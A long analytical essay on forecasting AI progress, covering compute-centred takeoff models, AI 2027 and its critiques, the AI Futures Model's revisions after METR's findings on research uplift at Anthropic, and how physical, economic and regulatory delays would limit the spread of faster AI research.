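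Many of the inputs are guesses, so modellers usually give each one a range. In a *Monte Carlo* simulation, the program draws a value from every range, runs the simulation, records the dates, and repeats this thousands of times. If half of the runs reach a milestone by 2030, the median forecast is 2030. The spread of dates reflects uncertainty about the inputs, but not the chance that the modeller left out something important.

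### Davidson's compute-centred model

Tom Davidson built the forerunner of today's simulations at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He measured progress in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, and his key input was how much more of it AI would need to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them.

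Suppose it needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, which grows tenfold a year. Getting there would take four years. But AI that can do half of all tasks can also do a lot of AI research. If its help makes effective compute grow a hundredfold a year from the halfway point, two years in, getting there would take three years.

Davidson's own estimate was also roughly three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Progress in his model is continuous but still leaves little time to react.

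To get calendar years, Davidson also needed the total effective compute required for human-level AI. He based this on estimates of how much computing the human brain does, as Cotra had in 2020, and his settings gave a date of 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have since grown faster than he expected, and that the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

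### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Unlike most scenarios, it came with simulation code and five research appendices. Its main milestones are a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and general superintelligence. The takeoff appendix assumed that these systems would make AI research about 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times as fast, respectively, as it would be with only human researchers.

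The story moves faster than its authors' median forecast at the time, but its dates are close to what most of them considered the single most likely year. Their medians were later because AI could arrive decades after the most likely year but not decades before it. Parts of the plot are less probable than the dates. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to AI systems developing the kind of goals they have in the story, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

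The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the timelines model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Lifland released a revised model in June 2025, which in titotal's view addressed some of the objections but left most unanswered. A central dispute was over *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. An AI that starts with a horizon of one minute would then reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that starts with an hour. That date therefore depends largely on the 10%, which nobody has measured well, and hardly at all on AI's current time horizon, the best-measured number in the model.

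The AI Futures Project kept the superexponential curve in its next model. The group argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point, which steady doubling never achieves. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the curve has already begun to bend upward, or how sharply it will.

The authors did concede that their first model had assumed too much acceleration from AI before coding was fully automated. Correcting this and other parts of the model pushed their forecast for full coding automation back by three to five years, more than all the new data had. Lifland had already distrusted the first model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder when his own median was 2030.

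### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The new model, released in December 2025, has three stages. The first ends with the *automated coder*, an AI system so capable that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster guesses what time horizon such a system would need, and the model extends METR's trend to that length to find how much effective compute the system requires. The model then calculates when a company will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's own help with research, and doublings of the time horizon that get easier or harder.

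The second stage ends with the *superhuman AI researcher*, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, separates the two milestones. Automated coding lets a laboratory set up experiments faster, but the experiments still need chips, so extra coding speed helps less and less. Better taste lets it learn more from each experiment. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly as effective compute grows.

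In the third stage AI does all the research, and the speed of takeoff depends on two rates: how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose a doubling of effective compute makes AI's taste 1.5 times as good but the next doubling 1.4 times as hard. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last, even with no new chips. If the two numbers are swapped, progress slows until more chips arrive. This is the same threshold as in the growth models, with taste in place of the number of researchers. Lifland's settings in the first version gave a 38% chance that better taste alone would be enough to make each doubling come sooner than the last.

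The simulated takeoffs range from a few months to an explosion that fizzles out. With Lifland's settings, the model produced a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. In August 2026 the team slowed the simulated takeoffs somewhat by including the training run required before a new algorithm can benefit the leading AI model.

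Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the AI Futures Project calls the rest intuitive guesses. The forecasters also adjust the model's output by judgement before publishing their dates.

### Which inputs move the date

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) contains the most damaging test of the December model. Changing only the parameter that makes each doubling of the time horizon easier or harder than the last could move the model's predicted date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

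A rough calculation shows why. In spring 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had published was 3.1 hours. The table starts from that figure, with a first doubling time of four months and a working year of 2,000 hours. It leaves out everything else in the model.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 25 | 27 |
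| The same time | 37 | 44 |
| 10% more time than the last | 57 | 73 |

The choice of row changes the date by years, and the historical data aren't enough to settle which row is right. Fithian's finding that difficulty rises unevenly with task length makes the choice harder, because a period of fast progress may only mean that models were passing through an easy part of the scale. The choice of column is no more certain, since nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

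METR's note recommended more direct measures, such as uplift. METR's own simpler model, which doesn't separate taste from coding, put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged both weaknesses of the time horizon and made coding uplift its preferred input. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain the idea in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* with a three-number model. The model takes today's coding uplift, subtracts one so that "no effect" counts as zero, and doubles the remainder at a fixed rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

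Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Raising the final uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the higher of METR's two trial estimates, adds a year. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, the date would be early 2030.

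The doubling time therefore matters most, but the evidence for it is thin and comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median for Claude Sonnet 4.5 among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the rise could come from comparing different people and different kinds of average. Kokotajlo allowed for some of this. The surveys implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and he chose five months.

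One reader of the update raised a more basic problem. A tool that makes programmers 20 times as fast may still be useless without them. The uplift at which a company could do without its engineers depends on whether AI can work independently, and measuring how much AI helps people doesn't show that.

### One forecaster's dates

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and has usually expected faster progress than his co-authors. His median forecasts moved by more than two years in eight months, before METR's report on Anthropic appeared.

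| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | The new model gave AI less credit for early acceleration |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Time horizons grew faster, and he lowered the horizon required |
| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 | New methods based on uplift and revenue gave similar dates |
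| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR found that progress at Anthropic had about doubled |

In December his instinct told him that the automated coder couldn't be more than five years away. He trusted the model slightly more, so he pushed his dates back.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. METR had revised its measure, and new models kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut, from three years to one, the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. It may well be sensible, but it rests on his judgement of one model rather than on a measurement.

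In August the forecasters began using the revenue method alongside the uplift method. A leading AI company's revenue had so far risen tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guessed how much such a company would earn when it reached the automated coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. Their agreement deserves less weight than that of three independent measurements, because he supplied the guesses for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously leaned toward answers they already believed.

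He also compared events with *AI 2027*. In the story, the automated coder arrives about 21 months after the publication date. At 75% of the story's speed, that would take 28 months, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take until early 2028. In August the team put the real pace at 70% to 90% of the story's, up from 65% in April. But this pace is an average of very different measures. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the team's own earlier estimate, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. Someone replying on the team's behalf said that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the story's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but uplift is a closer measure of the mechanism behind the story's events.

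Kokotajlo and his co-authors got different dates from the AI Futures Model because they used different settings. In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of reaching it by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. A date attributed to the model is therefore ambiguous unless the planner quoting it says whose settings were used.

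### A result the model gave under 4%

Revisions had been gradual until METR's findings in November. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI, since Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

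Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. According to Zvi, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The December revision had pushed the model's dates back mostly by assuming less acceleration before full automation. METR found a large acceleration in that period, so the model was too slow there. By this measure, uplift went from far behind the schedule in *AI 2027* to five months ahead of it. AI's contribution may really have grown that fast during 2026, but the earlier estimate may also have been too low, or METR's too high.

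Lifland and colleagues then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several other ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of their own uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
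| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The first method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The two dates for uplift per index point depend on whether AI's contribution grew gradually, as staff reports suggest, or was close to zero a year ago. If it grew gradually, its recent growth was slower, which gives the later date.

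After weighing these, all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Since August, the team has conditioned all its forecasts on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so a long pause would delay the milestone without showing that the forecast was wrong.

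The six methods in the table give about the same year, but they overlap heavily. The straight line for taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Two of the others rely on Anthropic's own ratings or staff reports, and METR's result helped set the recent trend. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates would be too early. Most of the simple extensions could also give dates that are too late, because they ignore further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work.

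### Filtering a model that has just failed

The February 2027 date comes from using the old model with all its ranges and keeping only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November at least matched METR's figure. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings would meet that condition.

This is legitimate in principle. An event given a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, and when it does, it makes sense to consult the runs that contained it. But those runs are informative only if the real speed-up happened for reasons the model includes. Anthropic may have benefited from a larger training run, or from a new training method that will soon give diminishing returns. The model would count either as evidence that AI's taste is improving quickly, and would project that improvement forward.

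In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026, which outsiders can partly check. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, mentioned in the August update, support this for tasks with checkable answers, on which Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as human experts. Kirgis and colleagues' rejected papers and METR's tests of evaluation design are evidence against it for open-ended work. If AI's taste on open-ended work is still well below the median researcher's, most of the surviving runs started with AI's research taste set too high.

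The filter also treats METR's estimate as exact, though METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. A less strict method would compare how likely METR's findings are under a large acceleration and under a small one. Suppose the findings are five times as likely if AI's true contribution is 1.7 or more than if it is lower. A 4% starting chance that the contribution is that large would then rise to 17%. The findings would have to be 24 times as likely to raise it to 50%, yet the filter sets it to 100%. The authors never trusted the model completely, so their own starting chance was presumably above 4%, but the example shows how strongly the filter affects the result.

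When Lifland and colleagues also required AI's speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the surviving runs had slower growth. They said they had looked for reasons why the model failed but reached no strong conclusions. Until they can explain the failure, the filtered model is a reasonable way to see what METR's result would mean if the old model were otherwise right. It is a poor basis for choosing between February 2027, which can be tested soon, and a date a year or two later.

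### Forecasters who moved less

Much of the disagreement since November is about whether automating AI research sooner also means a faster takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He splits the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first link. He learns less from them about the second, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still start to limit progress later, and some new algorithms may work only in ever larger training runs.

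Davidson also argues that people who doubt AI caused the speed-up still have to raise their estimate of some part of the loop if they accept that progress doubled. If research effort did not rise much, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third link. Doubters can still reply that a one-off gain made research easier for a while, or reject the doubling itself.

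Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks many who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own acceleration. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

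Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Other forecasters dispute whether it will compound. Mother Jones found that even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most thought such risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

Naam rejects the starting data. OpenAI's records show that the length of real research tasks its agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He finds a similar shortfall in data from Google. His evidence has the advantage of coming from actual work, but little of it is from Anthropic, which has released less detail. METR's doubling comes from Anthropic alone. Agents at OpenAI may still struggle to finish long tasks by themselves while researchers at Anthropic, working alongside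 their models, make progress twice as fast as before. In that case, a simulation that estimates self-improvement from unaided task length would start too low, and one that estimates it from the overall speed-up could put full automation too early.

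## How faster AI research would change the economy and society

An AI company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and most people's lives could still be much the same in 2030. How far the change spread would depend partly on whether AI improved only its own software or also improved chips and the rest of industry.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

The *software loop*, in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, drives a software intelligence explosion. Experiments and training runs usually add weeks or months to each round, but a single company can run the loop by itself with very little change outside the company.

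In the *chip technology loop*, AI also designs better chips and better ways of making them. Faster thinking shortens the design work, but someone still has to manufacture the chip, find its faults, mass-produce it and install it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it matches people, expect such physical steps to dampen self-improvement. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, infinitely many software doublings fit into eight months. If the physical steps took two years, that software explosion would be over before the first AI-designed chip reached a data centre. The chip would still raise the limit on how good the software could get.

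In the *industrial loop*, AI and robots make more of everything they need, including chips, power stations, mines and robots. The leading account is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. At present, extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them. If robots could do almost all of the skilled work, the industrial base could copy itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

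AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that if labour were no longer scarce, the economy's machines and buildings could produce a second set of themselves in about a year. Physical output now takes decades to double. The estimate uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from a series that uses the same method, shortens the time to between four and eight months by allowing for changes such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

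These are maximum rates, and today's economy is far from ready for them. It mostly serves consumers, so it would first have to expand the industries that make machinery and metals. Construction time also matters more when growth is fast. A factory that takes a year to build is hardly a delay if the economy doubles every 30 years, but if the economy doubles every year, it will be twice as large by the time the factory opens. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* also noted that getting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both metals as prices rose, but forecasters can't tell from tables of current purchases how much less they could use.

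The industrial loop would affect most people's incomes more directly than the other two. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that full automation of production would greatly reduce the share of income that goes to workers. Workers would get a smaller share of a much larger total, so their wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are to production.

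### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could transform technology even before an industrial explosion. Their argument has five steps:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers it would take to contribute as much, could grow about 25-fold a year. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold.
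3. Once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, which they think fairly likely within a decade or two, total effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.
4. To fit a century of progress at the usual rate into ten years, total effort has to rise about 600-fold over the decade, so it has to roughly double every year.
5. Even if training runs stop growing and AI doesn't set off a software explosion, AI research effort would still grow about fivefold a year. That makes about ten-million-fold over the decade.

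The 600 comes from a growth equation like the one for AI software, and a rough calculation gives a number of similar size. If research effort grows by 4% a year, the next century will contain about 1,260 years' worth of research at today's level. To do that much in ten years of steady growth, effort has to rise about 850-fold. With heavier losses from duplicated work (a λ of 0.6), it has to rise about 8,000-fold. Ten million is far above all these figures, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this part of the argument.

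The exact increase in thinking matters much less than whether ten million times as much thinking would produce anything like ten million times as much research. To allow for experiments and equipment, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the required increase to 10,000-fold. It then compares this with a ten-billion-fold increase, although its own table gives ten million for the conservative case. Even ten million is a thousand times the requirement. But a larger margin may not help if thinking can't replace experiments. If laboratories and equipment limit science as severely as scarce compute might limit AI research, no amount of thinking would be enough until someone built more of them.

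MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could get more out of old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful ones. They add that companies would have strong reasons to pay for more equipment, and that people could run more experiments until robots took over the work. These are good reasons to expect scarce experiments to become more productive, but not to expect a gain of any particular size.

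They also argue that the slowest fields don't limit overall progress, because overall progress is an average. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could speed up enormously, while high-energy particle physics and drug development would speed up much less. This is true, but averaging makes "a century in a decade" less informative about daily life. A decade with several centuries' worth of mathematics and only the usual progress in medicine and housing could average out to a century of progress, and most people might notice little change. A scenario author therefore has to specify which fields speed up.

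People and institutions wouldn't speed up as much as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if history since 1925 had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. They also compare the speedup to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow AI down.

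### Letting the economy pay for the chips

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend current trends in computing without modelling who pays for them. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, makes that investment endogenous. It works as a cycle:

1. The world invests part of its output in chips, data centres, and research on hardware and software.
2. This increases effective compute.
3. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and more work on each.
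4. AI, people and other capital together produce more output, some of which goes back into step 1.

An imaginary planner tries to give a typical household the best consumption over time by deciding how much to invest. In the standard version of the model, the planner knows in advance how much automation each investment will bring.

Epoch's early results, in the announcement of *GATE*, show growth of 6% to 60% a year during the period of automation, or 2 to 20 times the usual 3%. Even with modest returns to research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but that passing 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70%.

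A rough calculation with GATE's default settings shows how partial automation can produce a few years of very fast growth, even if the remaining tasks hold back the rest. Suppose AI can do unlimited work on 30% of tasks and all workers move to the other 70%. The economy's total labour input then rises about 2.5-fold and stops there. Spread over five years, that is growth of about 20% a year. With half of the tasks automated, the limit is about sixfold, and with 90% it is about 350-fold. The growth continues only if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

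Potlogea and Ho also ran a more pessimistic version in which AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate, and workers who lose their tasks never move to other tasks. When AI has automated 40% of tasks, growth still reaches 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century.

The investment figures are much harder to believe. According to the standard version of GATE, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* puts capital spending by the five largest cloud-computing companies at roughly $380 billion that year and an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027. Even with investor uncertainty and uncaptured value included, GATE's figure is about 15% of world output.

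Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they can't fully explain it. GATE calculates what a planner should do, so companies that behave differently don't refute it. But thousands of investors have looked at the same opportunity and spent a small fraction of what the planner would. They may know about obstacles that the model leaves out and that could also slow growth. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

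Some of GATE's omissions make its growth too slow. It leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and its economy has to grow along with its software, so it can't represent a software explosion inside one company. Other omissions make growth too fast. It assumes that software can replace people at every task, including those that need robots, and it leaves out shortages of data and laws that reserve certain jobs for people. It also has no competing companies, prices or wages. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of omission come close to cancelling out. Epoch advises readers to use the model to understand how the parts interact and not to rely on its numbers.

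### The case for slow spread

At the other extreme, Potlogea and Ho cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues summarise this view, even human-level AI might change society about as much as the internet or smartphones did, and slowly enough for people to adapt.

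For an invention to spread, someone has to turn it into a reliable product, and customers have to buy it, learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. A hospital that gets an excellent diagnostic model still has to connect it to patient records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Faster AI research can get the model to the hospital sooner, but the hospital has to do this work at its own speed.

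The best reply is that AI may become much cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the result *cognitive industrialisation*, in which the work that today's best AI can do becomes a cheap commodity. This could happen even if the best models stopped improving, so AI could still spread to more of the economy. Low prices would help most where customers can adopt AI without reorganising, but they wouldn't settle who is responsible when a hospital's model makes a mistake.

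### Physical tests and compulsory waiting

Some delays come from the work itself, such as the time it takes to test an idea. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models discovery as a search in which an agent picks an idea, tests it and keeps it if it works. Luuk measures intelligence from 0, for an agent that picks at random, to 1, for one that always picks the best idea available. In this model, more intelligence makes the agent more likely to pick a good idea but doesn't shorten the test.

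Suppose one idea in ten is good and each test takes a month. By Luuk's formula, an agent with an intelligence level of 0.1 picks a good idea 19% of the time and needs about 5.3 months per success. An agent at 0.9 picks a good idea 91% of the time and needs about 1.1 months. The second agent is almost five times as fast, but no agent can average less than one month per success. If good ideas are rarer, the second agent's advantage grows, but it can never exceed nine times, the ratio of the two intelligence levels.

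In Luuk's simulations, when each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that picked perfectly needed about 95 times as long to finish. He also added *chokepoints*, steps at which the agent must wait for authorisation. In a digital setting with quick tests, these cut the 0.9 agent's advantage over the 0.1 agent from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. For example, if one agent needs nine months for a project and another needs one, a two-month wait for approval raises their times to 11 months and three, and the faster agent's advantage falls from ninefold to less than fourfold. Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow highly intelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in percentage terms, but both agents in the example lose the same two months, and the faster one still finishes first.

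The ceiling of nine is less certain than the minimum time per test, because it depends on placing the ordinary agent at 0.1, and nobody has measured where human scientists belong on this scale. If they belong at 0.009, the ceiling is 100. A more intelligent agent might also design better tests, each of which rules out many ideas at once, or run many tests in parallel in automated laboratories. Luuk acknowledges that tests in purely digital fields can be very fast, and that his simulation leaves out the reuse of earlier discoveries. He answers the objection that a superintelligent AI could work things out by reasoning alone with the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012.

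Genewein and colleagues pair each obstacle to further AI progress with something that could counter it. These four matter most for the wider economy:

| Obstacle | What could counter it |
|---|---|
| Investment, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, more efficient AI, and large-scale construction |
| Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out | More AI researchers who choose better experiments |
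| People can't evaluate superhuman work fast enough | AI help with evaluation, though doing this safely is an unsolved problem |
| Accidents, misuse or a public backlash lead to a deliberate slowdown | Commercial pressure and international competition |

They think the second obstacle may be only minor. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training people takes years, but a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by postponing other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. The copies would still need to run experiments. The fourth obstacle is different in kind, because competition could prevent a slowdown without fixing whatever had made people want one.

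### Developing a drug with faster thinking

Drug development shows how these limits combine. The table divides each stage into thinking (design, planning and analysis) and waiting for physical tests, patients or officials, then shows the effect of thinking ten times as fast. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Thinking | Waiting | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a promising molecule | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 1.2 years |
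| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Trials in people | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.55 |
| Application and official review | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Whole process | 3.5 | 8.5 | 12 | 8.85 |

Making the first stage 2.5 times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only about four more months.

Better thinking could also reduce failures. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials now succeeds, and AI raises this to three in ten by choosing better molecules. The same number of trials would then produce three times as many medicines, but each would still take almost nine years. Patients would therefore see few extra drugs for most of the first decade, even though the rate of discovery had tripled.

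Companies and regulators would have to change how they test and approve drugs to shorten the wait itself. If they halved the waiting time in human trials, the whole process would take about six years. Procedure causes some of the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice. Officials could change such a rule quickly, but a trial that checks for side effects after two years of treatment would still take at least two years.

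## Whether scenarios should assume the pace or model it

The medicine, jobs or wars in a scenario set in 2035 depend on how good AI is by then, so the scenario's author needs a pace of AI progress. Some authors assume one, which makes the pace exogenous. Others calculate it from the chips, money, people and AI systems that go into research, which makes it endogenous.

The best reason to assume the pace is that nobody has measured AI's effect on AI research well enough to calculate much from it. An assumption is also easy to find and change. A reader who thinks 3.5-fold annual growth in training compute is too high can try 2.5-fold and see what difference it makes. The main argument for calculating the pace instead is that, under an assumed pace, earlier AI progress cannot speed up later progress, and that effect may matter more than anything else in the scenario.

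The two sides seldom argue with each other directly, and some people only imply their view. The Centre for Future Generations chose a growth rate of training compute for each scenario and lowered it every year to allow for limits on power, chips and data. It wanted scenarios that policymakers could use and compare. It doesn't argue against modelling feedback, and even names rapid feedback loops as one reason traditional foresight tools struggle with AI. Only the design of its scenarios implies a preference for an assumed pace, and the same is true of the British government's scenarios.

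The Centre's preference for causally independent drivers will also tend to make a team leave out the feedback loop, because the drivers in a loop depend on each other.

Cunningham and colleagues argue for modeling the pace. They call measuring the strength of the feedback, and extrapolating when it might become self-sustaining, "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether such an acceleration will happen. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy implies a similar view, because the speed of takeoff is an output of his simulation.

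### A decade of progress in three years

Suppose two scenario authors start with AI capabilities rising 30 points a year on an index like Epoch's, about twice the rate between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. One keeps that pace constant, while the other has it rise smoothly, doubling every year.

| Time since the start | Points gained at a constant pace | Points gained if the pace doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
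| 1 year | 30 | 43 |
| 2 years | 60 | 130 |
| 3 years | 90 | 303 |
| 10 years | 300 | About 44,000 |

If the pace of progress doubles every year, three years bring as much progress as ten years at a constant pace. If a government had planned for a constant pace from late 2026, the problems it expected in 2036 would arrive before the end of 2029.

After one year, though, the two runs are only 13 points apart. The doubling run's pace over that year is about 1.4 times the constant run's, a smaller gap than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic (1.3 to 3 times). The difference becomes clear in the second year, when the doubling run gains 87 points and the constant run another 30. By then, the doubling run is only a year from passing 300.

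Neither run is a forecast. By Epoch's rule of thumb, 300 points would mean 60 doublings of METR's time horizon, and nobody knows what that would look like. The 44,000 figure mainly shows why a feedback model needs limits if it is run for a decade.

Even the seemingly cautious choice of a constant pace contains an assumption about feedback. Without growth in human labour and compute, progress stays steady only if the feedback is exactly at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Companies have so far kept adding people and chips. An author who assumes the same pace until 2036 must expect that they will keep adding enough, or that AI's help will offset any shortfall without speeding up progress.

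### How much a calculated pace depends on a few exponents

A calculated pace can be fragile too, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through an example. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) notes that they also include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

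One model assumes that AI does all AI research and that neither chips nor data hold it back. It averages published estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives 1.40 for λ (the exponent on research effort) and 1.01 for β (how fast ideas get harder to find). With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

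A λ of 1.40 means that twice the research effort produces 2.6 times the progress, but duplicated work should keep the gain below two times. If λ is 0.6 and the returns to research (r, which is λ divided by β) stay the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of a year and a half. Also, if compute supplies two thirds of research input, acceleration on fixed chips needs an r of 3, well above the average here of about 1.4.

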